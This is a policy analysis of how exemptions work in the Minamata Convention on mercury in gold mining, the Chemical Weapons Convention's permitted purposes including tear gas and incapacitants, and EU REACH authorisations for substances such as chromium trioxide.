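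Membership figures don't settle the question either. Many large gold-mining countries joined, but by mid-2025 Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar had given notice of significant mining and still not joined, so the permission to use mercury was not enough to bring them in. Some other mining countries had already outlawed mercury in mining. An international ban would not have required them to change their laws, though it would have drawn attention to how poorly they enforced them.

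### Whether a ban would drive miners underground

The argument for allowing mercury use that has the most evidence concerns enforcement. Keane set it out in *The Minamata Convention* in 2013. She was an analyst at the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had sued the EPA for allowing too much methyl bromide, so she was unlikely to oppose strict bans in general.

Keane wrote that mercury was still widely used in several countries that had growing numbers of small-scale miners and had made its use a crime. She did not name the countries. Miners will not give up their income without a profitable alternative. If the law treats them as criminals, they buy mercury on the black market and become harder to reach with training and equipment. Keane also cited reports, which she called anecdotal, that some miners burned amalgam inside their homes to avoid detection, exposing their families to the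 vapour.

National bans can be weak in practice. The Philippines prohibited mercury in small-scale mining in 2012, under Executive Order 79, but in 2025 miners there told the campaign group BAN Toxics that they used 20 to 40 kilograms a month and usually bought it from hardware stores and gold-buying shops near the mines. BAN Toxics' *Minamata Convention COP6 CSOs urge immediate action toward a just transition* (2025) also reported finding sellers on Facebook Marketplace, Lazada and Shopee. An earlier national report had blamed diversion from dental supplies, but these findings suggest illicit trade is the more likely source. The ban may still have had some effect, since the interviews can't show how much mercury miners would have used without it.

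Keane's argument is weaker against an international ban than against a national one. The countries she described had banned miners from using mercury while other countries could still legally produce and export it. An international ban could cut off that supply without punishing miners. Keane expected the treaty's trade restrictions to make mercury more expensive and harder to find. Her evidence is a good reason not to prosecute miners, but it doesn't show that governments should keep approving mercury exports for their use.

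### What the action plans have achieved

The secretariat's 2025 note lists when each party gave notice and submitted its plan.

| Stage reached by mid-2025 | Parties |
|---|---|
| Gave notice of significant mining | 51 |
| Submitted an action plan | 35 |
| Submitted a plan at least three years earlier | 18 |
| Submitted a genuine progress review | 0 |

Ten of the 16 parties without a plan had given notice more than three years earlier. They include Bolivia, Brazil, Mexico, Peru and the Philippines, so some of the most important mining countries are among the most overdue. Peru gave notice in May 2015 and still had no plan ten years later.

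When parties were asked for a review in their first full national reports, four attached other documents. Two sent their action plans, one sent a study on which it had based its plan, and one sent a legal report. The lack of reviews was partly due to timing, because the reports covered the period to the end of 2020, when no plan was yet three years old. But by mid-2025, 18 plans were more than three years old, and the secretariat found that many plans lacked detailed procedures for a review.

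Without reviews, the best available measure is the total amount of mercury miners use. UNEP's *Artisanal and Small Scale Gold Mining Business Plan 2013* (2013) estimated use in 2011 at 877 to 1,940 tonnes. IPEN's *Quick Views on the Minamata Convention on Mercury*, a briefing from late 2025, put current use at around 2,000 tonnes a year, probably an underestimate, and described known use as roughly unchanged over five years. The 2011 range is too wide to show whether use has risen, and IPEN is campaigning for a ban. Still, neither estimate suggests a fall like methyl bromide's after 2005.

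Help for miners has been effective on a small scale. By June 2024 planetGOLD, the main international programme, had prevented 33.8 tonnes of mercury emissions, less than 2% of one year's mercury use. It had also supported about 12,400 miners, less than 0.1% of the people in the sector, in joining the formal economy. Later projects may do better. The Global Environment Facility expects the mercury projects it approved between mid-2022 and mid-2025 to cut 911 tonnes, though these projects are not limited to gold mining.

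### Smuggling and the price of gold

In their reports for 2021–22, 14 of the 51 parties that commented on challenges described problems with mercury trade, including smuggling, that could be linked to gold mining. IPEN noted that 16 parties reported having neither specific nor general consent for all their mercury exports and did not explain why they allowed the exports.

Mexico and Indonesia have reported serious problems with illegal mercury mining. IPEN reports that smugglers take large quantities from Mexico to Peru, Bolivia and Colombia, and that organised crime is involved. Traders can also move cinnabar, the ore of mercury, because the treaty's trade controls cover mercury metal but not most of its compounds. Ending the legal trade would not directly affect these routes, but it would let customs officers seize any shipment not bound for disposal.

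High gold prices make mercury use in small-scale mining harder to manage. Gold rose from $400 an ounce to almost $1,700 in less than a decade, and a United Nations study linked the rise to greater mercury use, according to a Reuters report carried in Mines and Communities' *Mercury poisoning and the gold curse* (2013). By November 2025 gold had reached record prices again.

IPEN expects a ban on international trade to make mercury much more expensive and so push miners towards other methods. The effect depends on how much of a miner's income goes on mercury. Suppose, for illustration, that recovering one gram of gold takes two grams of mercury, which cost 20 cents at $100 a kilogram. If a trade ban makes mercury ten times as expensive, those two grams cost $2, which is about 16% of the value of the gold at $400 an ounce but less than 4% at $1,700. A price rise that might once have persuaded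 miners to switch could therefore have little effect now.

The price of mercury may not be the main obstacle to switching. Keane argued that mercury often recovers less gold than other methods do. If so, many miners would earn more by switching even at today's mercury prices, and are held back by a lack of training, equipment or a buyer who doesn't also supply their mercury.

### The November 2025 conference

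Gold mining returned to the parties' agenda in 2022 for the first time since their first conference in 2017, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21–25 March 2022* (2022). At the sixth conference, in Geneva in November 2025, Brazil proposed measures to trace gold through the supply chain and to support families who depend on mining. Colombia, Indonesia, Ecuador, the Philippines and the African countries supported the proposal, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom welcomed it but wanted more discussion.

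A working group spent parts of three days on the text. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported during the talks that some delegates worried about new mandates and costs, and some wanted to simplify the more prescriptive parts on supply chains. The group removed a proposed digital platform. Several mining countries backed stronger measures on gold buyers than the conference adopted, so mining countries were not simply resisting controls.

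Decision MC-6/8 calls on governments to submit overdue plans and review their progress. It encourages them to make gold buyers more responsible and to publish information on where gold comes from, but it doesn't require either. It also refers to "gold mining, including artisanal and small-scale gold mining", whereas the secretariat's draft mentioned only artisanal and small-scale mining. In some regions, much of the mercury goes to illicit medium-sized operations, which Article 7 doesn't cover.

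The decision sets no end date for mercury use. IPEN wanted two amendments, one to end the permission to use mercury in gold mining by 2032 and one to end the global mercury trade. Neither was on the agenda, and IPEN planned to find governments willing to propose them for the next conference. It nonetheless complained afterwards, in *Mercury Treaty Fails to Address the Gold Mining Crisis*, that delegates had not taken strong action towards a ban.

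The same conference did set an end date for dental amalgam, the mercury-based material in some fillings. African countries had formally proposed a phase-out date at an earlier conference and again in 2025. All but two parties accepted 2030. To reach agreement, the parties settled on 2034, with an exception for patients whose dentists consider amalgam necessary. Dentists are also much easier to find and regulate than miners.

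IPEN argues that the permission encourages governments to tolerate mercury use by implying that gold extraction matters more than human rights and isn't feasible without mercury. IPEN's 2032 date makes some sense, because existing mercury mines must close by about then. Its weakness is the number of miners who would need help first, since even the lower estimate of 14 million is more than a thousand times the number planetGOLD had helped into the formal economy by mid-2024.

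The argument that a ban would reduce participation is weaker now than in 2013. An amendment to the treaty's text binds only the parties that ratify it, so a mining country could decline a ban and remain a member, still bound by Article 7. But the countries with the most mining might decline, leaving the ban to apply mainly where few people use mercury to extract gold.

The next conference is due in Geneva on 14–18 June 2027. Before then, the secretariat is to review what the action plans have achieved and compile experience with tracing and certifying gold. It has asked for voluntary contributions to pay for this work, according to the Minamata Convention website. The parties will also consider the first evaluation of whether the treaty is working. Any progress reviews for these assessments would have to come mainly from the national reports due at the end of 2025, because the next reports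 are not due until six months after the conference.

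## Permitted purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Like the Minamata Convention, it lets some uses of toxic chemicals continue indefinitely, but only for certain purposes and in quantities that fit those purposes. It also caps each country's holdings of the most dangerous chemicals at one tonne.

These limits have worked much better for industry than for law enforcement. Companies have handled toxic chemicals under the treaty for almost thirty years, with few known cases of a member government turning them into weapons. The treaty also permits tear gas for law enforcement, and Ukraine accuses Russia of using it against Ukrainian soldiers more than 14,000 times. Until 2021, the law-enforcement exemption arguably also covered the kind of chemical that killed 125 people in a Moscow theatre.

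### A ban defined by purpose

Unlike the Stockholm and Minamata conventions, the Chemical Weapons Convention covers every toxic chemical, whether or not it is listed. Article II of the treaty, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers, defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. A newly invented poison therefore falls under the ban at once, without the years of review and bargaining that a Stockholm listing takes.

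The permitted purposes fall into four groups:

- Industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities.
- Protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks.
- Military uses that have no connection with chemical weapons and don't rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel.
- Law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

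The permitted purposes are scope exclusions rather than exemptions, but the condition on types and quantities keeps them from making the ban meaningless. A waterworks can justify a tank of chlorine by the amount of water it treats, but an army could not justify filling artillery shells with it. A laboratory that tests gas masks could not justify several tonnes of nerve agent. The condition is vague in less extreme cases because Article II doesn't say how much of a chemical each purpose requires.

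### Limits on the permitted uses

The treaty sets stricter limits for chemicals on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains advanced weapon agents and their precursors. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* notes that most of them have no relevance to legitimate business. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more commercial uses. The schedules determine how closely the OPCW monitors a chemical, but the ban also applies to unscheduled chemicals.

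Governments must declare plants that make or handle scheduled chemicals above certain quantities, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them each year. In November 2026 Britain welcomed a return to 241 industry inspections under the 2027 budget (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals, in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, are the strictest. A country may use these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, which excludes general industrial and law enforcement uses. It may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

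The one-tonne ceiling is the same for every country, and no government can raise its own by pleading special circumstances. This avoids the yearly argument over need that took up so much of the methyl bromide meetings. The ceiling also rules out a legal arsenal, given that Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons after joining. However, a single release of much less than a tonne could still kill many people.

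The treaty regulates tear gas much more lightly. It defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. Article III requires governments to declare which of these agents they hold but not how much, and the OPCW doesn't routinely inspect the stocks. The condition on quantities applies to tear gas in principle, but nobody collects the figures needed to check whether a government meets it.

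### What the chemical industry gained

Without an exemption for industrial purposes, the treaty would have outlawed ordinary production of chlorine and pesticides, and no government with a chemical industry would have joined it. This exemption therefore did win participation, but it is weak evidence about harder cases because omitting it was never a realistic option. The dispute in the United States was about the cost of inspections and the risk to trade secrets.

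The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, supported U.S. ratification. Its members would keep their permitted uses and avoid the treaty's restrictions on trade in scheduled chemicals with countries outside it. The association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports.

Opponents said they were protecting the same companies. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that inspections would impose heavy additional costs on them, and another of the foundation's papers with the same title, Spring (1996), called the treaty a burden to business. This argument was less convincing because the firms that would bear much of the cost supported the treaty.

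Industry support alone was not enough to win Senate approval. Writing in September 1996, Spring expected the Senate to vote that week, but it did not vote until 24 April 1997. By then supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 conditions, which U.S. Senate (1997) sets out in full. Several protect business. The president must certify every year that the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals aren't significantly harming American firms. If a site's owner refuses to admit inspectors, the government needs a search warrant. If an OPCW employee leaks trade secrets and the organisation doesn't waive the employee's immunity, the United States withholds half of its regular contribution unless the government has settled the matter with the injured company.

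Another condition forbids sending any sample collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. This may be the most damaging of the business protections, because other governments trust an inspection when independent laboratories analyze the samples. If every country insisted on testing its samples at home, few governments would trust a clean result.

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. Approval needed a two-thirds majority, so the treaty would have failed if eight supporters had voted no. Before the vote, Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, presented that day's agreement on search warrants and tear gas as an important step and cited an appeal by former presidents Bush and Ford. Any of several influences could have been decisive with such a narrow margin, and the vote doesn't show which one was.

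The evidence of conditional consent is still better here than for DDT or air conditioning, because the Senate wrote its conditions into the resolution. The United States ratified the next day, four days before the treaty took effect. Enough other countries had already ratified for it to take effect without the United States, so the Senate could not get the text changed. The treaty also forbids reservations, but the Senate could specify how the United States would read and apply it, and did so for tear gas.

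### The compromise on tear gas

One reason to ban tear gas in war, even though police use it on crowds, is that it can drive soldiers out of shelter and into gunfire. Another is that troops under attack can't easily tell it from something deadlier, so they may retaliate in kind. American forces had used tear gas in Vietnam, and the United States wanted to keep some military uses, but many other governments wanted to ban them all.

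As a compromise, Article I forbids the use of riot control agents "as a method of warfare", while Article II allows it for "law enforcement". The treaty defines neither term. This presumably made the compromise easier to accept, and it left room for later disputes.

The Senate's condition 26 required Clinton to certify that the treaty did not restrict American use of riot control agents, even against combatants, in three situations. These are peacetime operations in an area of conflict where the United States is not a party to the fighting, peacekeeping with the host country's consent, and peacekeeping with a Security Council mandate to use force. The condition also barred him from changing Executive Order 11850 of 1975, which allows tear gas in war only for defensive, life-saving purposes such as rescuing downed aircrew. The Arms Control Association called this a gray area and expected that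 some parties might question whether the condition was consistent with the treaty.

The concession may have helped to win the vote, but it also set a precedent, because a powerful member had announced exceptions to the ban on tear gas in war that aren't in the treaty's text. The precedent doesn't extend to a country that uses tear gas to attack enemy trenches in its own war, since that fits none of the Senate's three situations and isn't defensive as the executive order uses the term.

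### The Moscow theatre and the 2021 decision

In October 2002, armed attackers held hostages in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre. Russian special forces ended the siege with an aerosol of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, and the aerosol killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. The article called it the only large-scale use of such chemicals to date.

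The treaty left unclear whether police may use incapacitating chemicals to end a siege. It defines toxic chemicals to include those that cause temporary incapacitation, so the ban covers them unless a permitted purpose applies. Ending a siege looks like law enforcement, which Article II permits. The article describes this purpose as "including" riot control, which implies that police may use some chemicals other than riot control agents.

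The opposing argument was that, under the condition about types and quantities, a chemical isn't a suitable type for policing if it can't subdue a crowd without a serious risk of killing some of the people in it. In 2018 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board gave this argument some support, reporting that such chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols. The board also concluded that they don't meet the treaty's definition of a riot control agent.

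On 1 December 2021 the parties settled the question by adopting the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares this use inconsistent with law enforcement. It also makes clear that munitions specifically designed to cause harm by releasing these chemicals are chemical weapons. Australia, Switzerland and the United States started the initiative, which took years of work according to the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021). The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and China and Russia voted against. The supporters were 89% of the states voting for or against, but only 44% of the treaty's members.

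The decision came 19 years after the siege. Unlike a methyl bromide exemption, the law-enforcement permission continues until critics win a majority against a particular use, so the delay helped any government that wanted to keep the option.

Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision was contrary to the Convention and didn't specify which chemicals it covered. According to the Russian state agency TASS, he said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other areas. The point about agriculture is weak, because the decision concerns only aerosols for law enforcement and doesn't affect other permitted purposes. The lack of a list makes the decision less precise, but a list would let a government switch to a similar chemical that wasn't on it.

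A better objection is that a government that voted against the decision may deny being legally bound by it, because the decision interprets the treaty without amending it. That government could cite the American court's reasoning in *NRDC v. EPA*.

The United States' *Condition 10(C) Report*, a yearly compliance report required by another of the Senate's conditions, explains the initiative partly as a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. An army can later use a chemical that a laboratory developed for the police. As long as the police use was arguably legal, other governments had little basis for challenging the research.

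### Tear gas in Ukraine

Earlier in Russia's war against Ukraine, the OPCW considered both sides' accusations of chemical weapons use insufficiently substantiated, Kyiv Independent reported. The OPCW later established that tear gas was present at the front, but not who used it.

OPCW (2024) reported the first confirmation that November, when two laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. A second report, in February 2025, confirmed CS in samples from three more incidents, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

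The third, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), describes the checks in detail. An OPCW team made two trips to Ukraine about an incident of 28 February 2025, received seven samples and interviewed six people. It compared their accounts with messages on their phones and with the dates and locations in photo and video files. Two laboratories independently found CS in both grenades and in the soil and plants around them. The team confirmed that Ukraine could account for who had held the samples at each stage.

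None of the three reports named a culprit. OPCW staff said their mandate was to determine whether the grenades had been found along the front line and "never to look at where the grenades came from", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

Ukraine's own investigation, sent to the other parties in November 2026, concluded that Russian forces had used a drone to drop a canister of CS on Ukrainian troops in September 2024 (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). Part of the evidence was a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Ukraine's foreign ministry also said that a Russian state defence company mass-produces the grenades and sends them to a military arsenal, which supplies units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*.

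Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them. Its envoy claimed that the report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russian diplomats had earlier complained that the OPCW was exceeding its mandate and ignoring Russian evidence (TASS, *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances*). TASS also stressed that the Ukrainian side had collected all the samples.

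The point about the samples is partly valid, because no check made after collection can completely rule out planted evidence. But planting it would have required matching witnesses, recordings and documents for several incidents. The OPCW endorsed Ukraine's methods but did not itself find Russia responsible. Ukraine counts 14,000 incidents in total, and the OPCW's three reports cover five of them.

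Britain told the parties that Russia was violating Article I. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that officials from 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop and wanted the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. Those 34 countries are less than a fifth of the membership, so most governments have avoided publicly joining them.

Elections to the OPCW's Executive Council are a broader but cruder measure of Russia's standing. Russia lost its seat in 2023 with 65 votes, one short of the minimum, then received 51 in 2025 and 46 in 2026, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Governments vote for many reasons, but Russia's support has shrunk as the evidence has accumulated.

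### Whether the permission caused the breaches

If Ukraine's account is right, the law-enforcement permission probably did not cause the tear gas attacks. Russia denies the attacks and does not claim that they were law enforcement. Britain also says that Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent on its soil in 2018, which no permitted purpose could cover. A government willing to do that is unlikely to have used tear gas only because the treaty lets police have it.

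The permission did provide cover for the preparations. Police in most countries use tear gas, so a factory that fills the grenades and an arsenal that stores them attract little suspicion. Ukraine says the grenades came through a military supply chain, which suggests that Russia wasn't diverting police stocks. A complete ban would have made the factory illegal, and other governments could have challenged it before the war. But such a ban would also have required nearly every government to take tear gas away from its police, and many would probably have refused to join.

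The permission mattered more in the Moscow siege because it gave Russia an arguable legal basis for the operation and for developing and storing the chemical beforehand. Without the permission, the government might still have used the chemical, with hundreds of hostages in danger, but developing and storing it would have clearly breached the treaty.

The exemption for industrial purposes has held up better than the one for tear gas, partly because the companies that hold the chemicals usually have no use for weapons. Inspectors can also compare a pesticide maker's records with its output and check in peacetime whether it makes more of a chemical than its customers need. Tear gas is harder to control because the same government commands the police and the army and may also own the factory, and because inspectors can't tell whether it will be used as a method of warfare until that happens.

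Inspectors see only a fraction of chemical plants each year, so they may have missed some diversion of industrial chemicals to weapons. In one known case, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force dropped chlorine on the towns of Saraqib and Douma in 2018, more than four years after Syria joined the treaty. Chlorine has so many ordinary uses that it isn't on any schedule, and, as with tear gas, a government can hold it without declaring how much it has.

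Britain wants the parties to substantially reform verification at their next review conference, in 2028. Inspectors would learn little from a declaration of how much chlorine a country holds, because the legitimate quantities are so large. A declaration of its army's tear gas would be more useful, since an army has little need of it for domestic riot control.

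## EU chemicals law: the applicant must justify continued use

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a company hold a toxic chemical for a permitted purpose without seeking approval. By contrast, REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, bans the use of some of the substances the EU considers most dangerous from a set date, and a company that wants to continue must apply and justify its use. REACH is a regional law, but it puts the burden of proof on the user more clearly than these treaties do, and companies have filed hundreds of applications under it.

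REACH binds every EU member state automatically, so its exemptions, called authorisations, can't persuade a state to join. It can therefore be used to test only the claim that exemptions weaken a prohibition. The possibility of authorisations may make governments more willing to ban a substance, but the record offers more evidence on whether exemptions entrench the users who get them.

The evidence is mixed on whether these exemptions weaken the ban. For almost half of the banned substances, no company has ever applied for permission to use them. But companies were still legally using chromium trioxide, which causes cancer, more than seven years after its ban took effect, because the Commission had not made a valid decision on an old application that covered them.

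### From candidate list to review period

Authorisation follows a fixed sequence:

1. A member state or the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) proposes a substance for the candidate list of substances of very high concern. Most of these cause cancer or reproductive harm, or persist and build up in living things. The list has reached 253 substances, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*.
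2. ECHA recommends priorities from that list. The European Commission, with the member states' agreement, moves some of them to Annex XIV, the list of substances that companies need authorisation to use.
3. Annex XIV gives each substance a sunset date, on which the ban starts, and a latest application date at least 18 months earlier.
4. An applicant describes its use, people's exposure and the possible alternatives, and usually estimates what stopping would cost society.
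5. Two ECHA committees give opinions. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) examines the danger to workers and the public. The Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis (SEAC) examines alternatives, costs and benefits.
6. The Commission drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it by qualified majority.
7. An authorisation comes with a review period, typically four, seven or twelve years. A holder that wants to continue must submit a review report at least 18 months before the period ends and make its case again.

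Under REACH, a ban starts on the sunset date, and the end of the review period corresponds to an expiry date in the treaties.

A company that applies by the latest application date may keep using the substance after the sunset date until the Commission decides, however long that takes. Late applicants have to stop at the sunset date and wait for a decision. This protects companies that apply on time from official delays, but a slow refusal also gives them extra years of use.

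### The two grounds for approval

The Commission must grant an authorisation if the applicant shows that the risk is adequately controlled, which broadly means keeping exposure below a safe level. Applicants can't use this ground for substances with no known safe level, including chromium(VI), the form of chromium in chromium trioxide.

For those substances, the applicant must show that the benefits of continued use outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Even then, the law permits but does not require the Commission to grant the authorisation.

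Applicants can often easily show that the benefits of continued use outweigh the risk. Suppose 50 workers each face an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of cancer over the review period, and each case is valued at €5 million. The expected number of cases is 0.05, so the risk is valued at €250,000. The applicant passes if closing the plant would cost society more than that.

In a decision on one user of chromium trioxide, the European Commission noted that the estimated cancer risks were higher than in comparable applications. SEAC had nevertheless concluded that refusing would cost society more than the harm to health, and the Commission responded to the higher risk by adding conditions on exposure and emissions. When the comparison favours applicants this much, the Commission has to rely mainly on the requirement that no suitable alternative exists to keep out unnecessary uses.

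### What the lead chromate rulings require

Lead chromates are yellow and red pigments for paint. In September 2016 the Commission authorised a company to keep selling two of them for certain uses, and Sweden challenged the decision in court that November. According to EVISA (2019), a chemistry information service, Sweden argued that the Commission knew that several member states had almost entirely phased out lead chromates and that many alternatives existed.

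The Commission had allowed the pigments only where no alternative could deliver the performance a customer needed. This left the company's customers to decide whether an alternative existed, a question the applicant should already have answered. The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in March 2019, treating the condition as a sign that the Commission had not finished its examination. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2021.

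ECHA explains in a note that, under these rulings, an applicant has not met the burden of proof and can't receive an authorisation if uncertainties remain about whether alternatives are available. A promise to resolve the uncertainty in a later review report isn't enough, according to *The European court annulled an authorisation*, an analysis by the environmental law group ClientEarth. ClientEarth also says that applicants must show the lack of alternatives with certainty, which slightly overstates the rule, since the Commission accepts negligible uncertainties.

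The EU requirement that applicants justify continued use is much stricter than the 2004 review of methyl bromide, in which weak evidence was often enough. EU courts also enforced the requirement against the Commission, unlike the American court in *NRDC v. EPA*.

The rulings also changed how alternatives are assessed. Previously, the assessment did not consider whether suitable alternatives were available in general, so an applicant could concentrate on its own difficulties. Now, if an alternative works for others but is not technically or economically feasible for the applicant, the applicant must submit a substitution plan with a timetable. A company can therefore ask for time to switch without having to argue that no alternative exists anywhere.

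The rulings should also reduce the disadvantage to those who switch early, which IPEN warned of over UV-328. In the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), an agency official said that being ahead in substitution ought to be an advantage.

### One application for much of an industry

Platers use chromium trioxide to give metal parts a hard, wear-resistant surface, and aircraft makers use it to prevent corrosion. Workers who breathe in chromium(VI) can develop lung cancer. The ban took effect on 21 September 2017.

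REACH lets a supplier apply for authorisation of a use on behalf of its customers. A group of suppliers did this for chromium trioxide, covering functional chrome plating, aerospace coatings, and surface treatment in industries from cars to architecture. Most of the companies doing the plating therefore didn't have to justify their continued use themselves.

Suppose an application costs €200,000 to prepare and 1,000 plating workshops need one. If they share a single application, each pays €200 and has almost no reason to look for an alternative. Separate applications would give each workshop a strong reason to look, but they would cost the industry €200 million and send the authorities 1,000 files.

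The Commission approved the joint application at the end of 2020, and the European Parliament challenged the decision. The Court of Justice annulled the approval for most of the uses on 20 April 2023 (Agence Europe, *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide*).

The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) explains that applicants must now describe the use precisely enough for a meaningful comparison with alternatives. Phrases such as "various items" or "for demanding sectors" are too vague. Applicants may group similar products, but an inspector must be able to tell which group a product belongs to. They must also justify both the function the chemical provides and the level of performance they need. A plater, for instance, would have to explain why a part needs a coating of a given hardness, since an alternative may give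 a softer coating that is good enough.

Exposure data must also represent every site in the application. An applicant that says customers won't accept an alternative needs solid evidence, including evidence that it tried to explain to them why it wants to switch.

The judgment did not stop anyone from using chromium trioxide. The Court kept the annulled authorisation in effect for a year so that the Commission could decide again. The Commission missed that deadline, so the original application again counted as undecided, and the rule protecting those who had applied on time took effect.

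| Period | Why the companies covered could continue |
|---|---|
| September 2017 to December 2020 | The application was awaiting a decision |
| December 2020 to April 2023 | The Commission had authorised the use |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | The Court kept the annulled authorisation in effect |
| From 20 April 2024 | The application was again awaiting a decision |

The Commission had still not taken a new decision by May 2025. The authorisation and its conditions, including monitoring, had lapsed in April 2024, although the use could continue. Parliament's victory therefore left users with fewer legal duties than before, at least for a time. The Commission noted that after an earlier annulment, the company concerned had voluntarily kept to at least some of the conditions of its authorisation.

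Parliament had not challenged the part of the authorisation that covered the tin-plated steel industry, but nobody asked to renew that part. Individual companies applied for their own authorisations instead, and the Commission granted them. Separate applications evidently work in some industries, though small plating workshops may find them much harder to afford.

### How the authorities have handled applications

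Companies had sought authorisation for 585 uses by June 2025, according to *Authorisation and Restrictions*, a presentation by an ECHA official (Doyle 2025). Chromium(VI) substances accounted for 55% of these uses. Companies had submitted no applications for 27 of the 59 substances on Annex XIV (46%).

Chromium makes up an even larger share of recent cases. ECHA received about 230 applications over five years, nearly 90% of them for chromium(VI), according to ChemRadar. Many came from individual users who no longer wanted to rely on a supplier's application after the 2023 judgment, and this caused a severe backlog.

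In October 2024 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised the Commission for taking an average of 14.5 months to prepare a draft decision, when the legal limit is three months. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions*, the Commission attributed the delays to a large increase in applications, not leniency towards applicants. The increase can explain the delays, but applicants benefit from them whatever the cause.

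The European Commission's *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026), a running list of outcomes, records refusals and withdrawals as well as approvals. CDX, a compliance data service, gives lead chromate compounds and certain uses of chromium trioxide as examples of applications that were refused or withdrawn. The Commission also approves some applications only in part, as it did in February for an Italian company that uses chromium trioxide (European Commission, 2026).

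The Commission has been more forgiving with incomplete applications than the lead chromate rulings might suggest. After the 2023 judgment, it found that 12 pending applications did not comply, mostly because the applicants had not justified the function or performance they needed, and it asked them for more information. This may be fair to companies that applied when expectations were looser, and the Commission had not yet decided their applications. But applicants that expect a second chance have less reason to submit a complete case the first time.

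The Commission also left older authorisations in place even where they had the same weaknesses. Nobody had challenged them within the two-month limit, so they were still presumed lawful. The Commission could have reopened them but chose instead to apply the stricter standard when their holders asked for renewal.

### Whether the duty to apply drives substitution

The 27 substances for which no company applied are the best evidence that placing the burden of proof on users leads them to switch to alternatives. Applying costs money and exposes a company's processes to scrutiny, so users with an affordable alternative have a reason to switch before the ban starts. This incentive would work even if the Commission approved every application, because a company won't apply if the application costs more than the substance is worth to it.

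But the count doesn't show what happened to the users. Some substances may have had few EU users to begin with, and some companies may have moved the work abroad. REACH also exempts some uses from authorisation, such as use as an intermediate in making other chemicals. Other companies may have chosen a substitute that is little better. Carlos de Prada, who runs a Spanish campaign against toxic chemicals, said in El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) that a restricted substance can be replaced by a similar, less-studied one.

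ClientEarth and the campaign group ChemSec take the opposing view, that the Commission has been too generous to those who do apply. In ClientEarth's *Judgment of the EU Court requires change of approach to chemical authorisation*, the two groups told the EU's industry commissioner that the Commission had applied a lenient policy from the start, and that an authorisation the Court had annulled was not an isolated mistake.

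A high approval rate alone wouldn't prove this. Companies that can switch cheaply mostly don't apply, so the applicants are those with the hardest cases or the most to lose. If 100 companies use equal amounts of a substance, 80 switch and the Commission approves applications from the other 20, the approval rate is 100% even though use has fallen by 80%.

The quality of the evidence is a better test, and on this the critics have a good case. The courts annulled two authorisations, one of which covered much of an industry, because the Commission had accepted inadequate proof about alternatives. The 12 deficient applications suggest that weak analysis was fairly common.

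Both readings can therefore be right, each for different users. The duty to apply probably pushes out companies with cheap alternatives, but it has had much less effect on the large group that shared one application for chromium trioxide. To measure the first effect properly, researchers would need to follow companies that used a substance before its listing and find out why each one stopped.

### Cost and relocation

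Industry objects that the process is expensive and uncertain, and that it drives work out of the EU. The last objection has some merit because imported parts don't need authorisation, as with UV-328 in aircraft. A factory outside the EU can plate a part with chromium trioxide and export it to Europe. The finished coating is metallic chromium, so it no longer contains the form that REACH bans. If that happens, the EU loses the jobs, and workers abroad are exposed to chromium trioxide instead.

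Outsiders cannot easily check an applicant's prediction that it would close or move if the Commission refused. The applicant gains by making this prediction because it raises the estimated cost of refusal. The stricter rule on customers' preferences addresses part of the problem, because a plater can no longer simply assert that its customers would buy chromium-plated parts from abroad.

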